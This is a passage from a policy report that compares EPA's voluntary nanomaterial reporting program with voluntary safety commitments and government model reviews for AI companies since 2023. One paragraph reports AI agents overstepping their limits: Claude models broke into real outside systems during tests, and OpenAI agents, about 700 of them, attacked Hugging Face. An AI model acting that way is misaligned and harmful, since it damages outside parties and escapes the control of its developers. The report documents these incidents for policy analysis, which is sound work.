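The case for the program is that it made the later rule possible. Malloy, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this the "precursive function" of voluntary measures in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, meaning that they lay the groundwork for binding ones. He was not surprised that firms volunteered so little, but he argued that regulators may have to show that voluntary reporting has failed before they can gather the political support and money to require it. He also thought better design could help. He pointed to a federal workplace-safety institute that got useful data by visiting firms and offering technical support, although visits are expensive and reach few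 firms.

The 2017 rule provides some evidence for Malloy's view. Companies objected that EPA already had plenty of information from the program, especially on silica and carbon black. EPA cited the interim report's finding that few firms had reported, and added that the submissions on those two materials described the whole industry rather than individual products. EPA also used the program's concept paper to explain which polymers the rule would cover. The poor response helped EPA defend the rule, but the objection shows that companies could use even a weak voluntary program to argue against regulation.

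The argument that the voluntary program had to fail first is harder to support. By January 2009 EPA had published clear evidence that volunteering was not enough, and it still took more than six years to propose a rule. Some of the main objections to a rule were legal, and no result from the program could have answered them. Companies argued, for example, that TSCA covers chemicals and not particle sizes, which was close to EPA's own reasoning in 2008 about what counts as a new chemical. The High Production Volume Challenge had also shown that EPA could announce a rule and ask for volunteers at the same time. The nanoscale program was useful preparation, but EPA could have gotten most of the benefit without delaying the rule.

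## Voluntary information-sharing by AI companies since 2023, compared with the EPA program

EPA mainly asked nanomaterial firms for information. Since 2023, AI companies have mostly made promises about their own conduct, such as testing models before release and guarding them against theft. They have promised governments much less information, usually in vague terms.

| Initiative | Promises about conduct | Promises of information | Who receives it |
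|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models, protect them from theft, study their risks | Share known dangers; report what models can and can't do | Governments, other companies, the public |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | None of its own | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | The public, through the OECD |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None of its own | Access to unreleased models for up to 30 days | The US government |
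| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor, board oversight | None to government | The company's own board |

Seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. One of the eight commitments was to work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and another was to report publicly on each model's abilities and limits. Companies had no standard form or deadline.

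The Hiroshima framework is closer to EPA's Basic Program. It grew out of a code of conduct the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Any organisation developing advanced AI can describe how it identifies and manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) covered the first 20 organisations to respond.

President Trump went further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The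 order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

The September accord contains no such offer of access. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

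### The unpublished review framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration finished the review framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented it to more than ten companies. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), those present agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

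Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a framework that covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files for others to download and run. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

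The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September after requesting the text of the voluntary AI framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the White House cyber office replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from release. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

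The government has released no participation figures either. EPA published its program's design, forecast and results. Without the same information for AI, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how well the review is working.

### Evidence on compliance

The best evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to grade the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero.

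A zero means a company had published no evidence of keeping the promise. The company may still have kept it, just as a blank on an EPA form did not prove that a firm had no data. This matters most for promises to secure model weights, because companies have good security reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The scores are better evidence of whether companies kept promises to report publicly, since a company can hardly do that without publishing anything.

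*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The questions and the companies changed between the two years, which may explain part of the fall.

Companies have been more open about security incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar failures. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

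Nanomaterial firms gave EPA almost no information this unfavourable to themselves. But the victims were outside companies that might have disclosed the incidents anyway, so these disclosures don't show that AI companies would report a failure only they knew about. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on AI law, said voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases.

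### Point-by-point comparison

People who have drawn lessons for AI from nanotechnology have mostly looked at nanotechnology as a whole. This report's comparison of AI commitments with the EPA program is an inference from the records of both.

**Participation.** Roughly one in twenty of the firms EPA thought eligible joined its program. Most leading AI developers, by contrast, have signed up when the White House asked. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, though Amazon and Microsoft made those commitments and did not sign the accord. The government can list the frontier developers and telephone them, whereas EPA never had a good list of nanomaterial firms. In June 2026, the White House publicly pressed Meta to join the government's model reviews (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), which would not have worked with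 nanomaterial firms because none was prominent enough.

Voluntary AI commitments therefore look more like the High Production Volume Challenge, in which large, identifiable chemical companies signed up readily and then fell behind on delivering data. The scores for the 2023 commitments fit that pattern, which suggests that the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much information companies will share.

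The number of participating companies can also overstate coverage. The review framework leaves out open models, so a developer could cooperate fully on its closed models and release an equally capable open one without review. EPA had a similar problem when a report on one form of titanium dioxide counted as coverage of the whole chemical.

**New tests.** EPA could not persuade firms to pay for testing, and only four joined the In-Depth Program. Under the AI review, companies give government staff access to an existing product, and the staff do the testing. This is easier for companies, and they have been willing to do it. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and that Google had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The biggest practical advantage of the AI arrangement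 is that evaluators can produce evidence that the company doesn't have or would prefer not to look for.

The tests are narrow, however. The order's threshold concerns hacking, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. They might not reveal whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its users. Companies were also reportedly encouraged to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to customers, but a company may already have been using the model internally for months before it is tested.

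EPA estimated that its program covered roughly 31 percent of the commercially relevant existing chemicals. No comparable estimate exists for voluntary AI reporting. Omissions are easier to spot in one respect, since anyone can see when a company releases a major model without a safety report. But outsiders cannot see a model that stays inside the company or an incident with no outside victim, and they have no equivalent of the product catalogues EPA used to find materials that firms had left out.

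The results of the government's tests are also secret. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. EPA's experience supports her concern, since critics used the figures the agency published to dispute its claim of success.

In the EPA program, information was kept secret because firms claimed it was confidential. In the AI review, the government itself imposes the secrecy, which covers even the rules. Some of this is reasonable, because publishing a hacking benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. It is harder to see why the participants' names or the review's legal basis need to be secret.

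It is also unclear who is responsible for the information. EPA ran its program itself, but several agencies share the AI review. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about the center's independence. An AI company knows less about who will see its unreleased model than a nanomaterial firm knew about who would see its data.

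Disclosure can create legal risk for AI companies, as it could for nanomaterial firms. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). California might have sued even if OpenAI had said nothing, since Hugging Face knew it had been attacked. Even so, the case gives other companies' lawyers a reason to advise disclosing less.

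The larger difference is that an AI company also takes a risk by staying out. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company worked with officials on security. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and officials had to approve each partner's access, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same Chinese outlet that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

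If they are right, high participation in the AI review is poor evidence that companies share information freely. Like participation in the High Production Volume Challenge, it would suggest that companies volunteer when they face a credible threat. The chemical companies, however, knew exactly which rule they were avoiding and how to avoid it, whereas AI companies are dealing with officials who have not published their criteria. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House in the summer to ask for those criteria.

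### The law available if volunteering fails

EPA could require reporting under TSCA, although it took eight years after its interim report to finish the rule. No federal statute gives an agency similar powers over frontier models. The Biden administration required some reporting from 2023 through an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Federal AI policy has therefore moved from limited mandatory reporting toward voluntary sharing, the reverse of what happened with nanomaterials. Export controls can keep a model off the market but are poorly suited to collecting safety data.

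States have moved much faster than EPA did. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, 26 months after the first White House commitments, while EPA issued its final rule nine years after launching its program. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), whereas EPA's 2017 rule requires neither audits nor tests.

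Several AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them. This is a better example of Malloy's "precursive function" than the EPA program was, because lawmakers could make an existing practice mandatory. Exemptions for small companies should also do less harm in AI than in nanomaterials. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and training a frontier model usually takes a great deal of money, whereas many nanomaterial makers had fewer than 20 staff.

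These state laws could still fall short because of details such as what counts as a critical incident. The 2017 rule defined a new form so narrowly that companies could change a material considerably without reporting it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) argued that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The laws may also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and his administration considered using federal grants to pressure states.

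The AI companies disagree about what should follow voluntary information-sharing. 高 reported that OpenAI wants a single federal law to replace state rules, while Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. Google proposed an industry-backed, federally supervised body to verify voluntary audits. Several leading AI companies accept some kind of binding law but disagree about which government should write it, whereas makers of nanomaterials mostly argued about whether EPA should have a reporting rule at all.

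### Arguments about non-binding rules

Gary Marchant, a law professor who co-wrote the account of why nanomaterial firms stayed away, still defends non-binding rules for AI. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulation to keep up, and that voluntary standards can start sooner, adapt more easily and apply across borders. He accepted that they are hard to enforce and suggested indirect pressure from, for example, insurers and funders.

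Officials designed the review framework in two months, which supports his point about speed, but EPA's program took more than two and a half years to design. California's law also weakens the argument that legislation always comes too late, at least for disclosure rules that leave technical choices to the companies.

Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) examines why some voluntary rules become the foundation for binding ones. Its example of success is the cybersecurity framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2014. Officials first built the framework into federal agencies' annual security audits, then in 2017 ordered the agencies to use it, with their technology budgets at stake. It spread to contractors, and several states gave companies that followed it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.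 The paper's example of failure is the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The government had no comparable leverage over how private companies used data, and no one in Congress sponsored a 2015 draft law.

Liu concludes that the government should use its position as a major buyer of AI. That could work faster than legislation, but NIST's framework remains voluntary for most private companies, and purchasing conditions apply only to companies that want government contracts. Using government power also takes political support. EPA had direct legal power over nanomaterial firms from the start, but without that support its rules spent years in White House review.

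Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley take a more favourable lesson from nanotechnology in *Navigating Advanced Technology Transitions* (2023). They credit the field's early investment in understanding risks and its willingness to involve social scientists, campaigners and the public, and they urge AI developers to do the same. Their argument is about the whole field, so it is compatible with the poor results of one reporting program. EPA was open in the way they recommend, since it designed its program in public. The White House, by contrast, showed its draft review framework to at least three AI companies and has refused to publish the final version.
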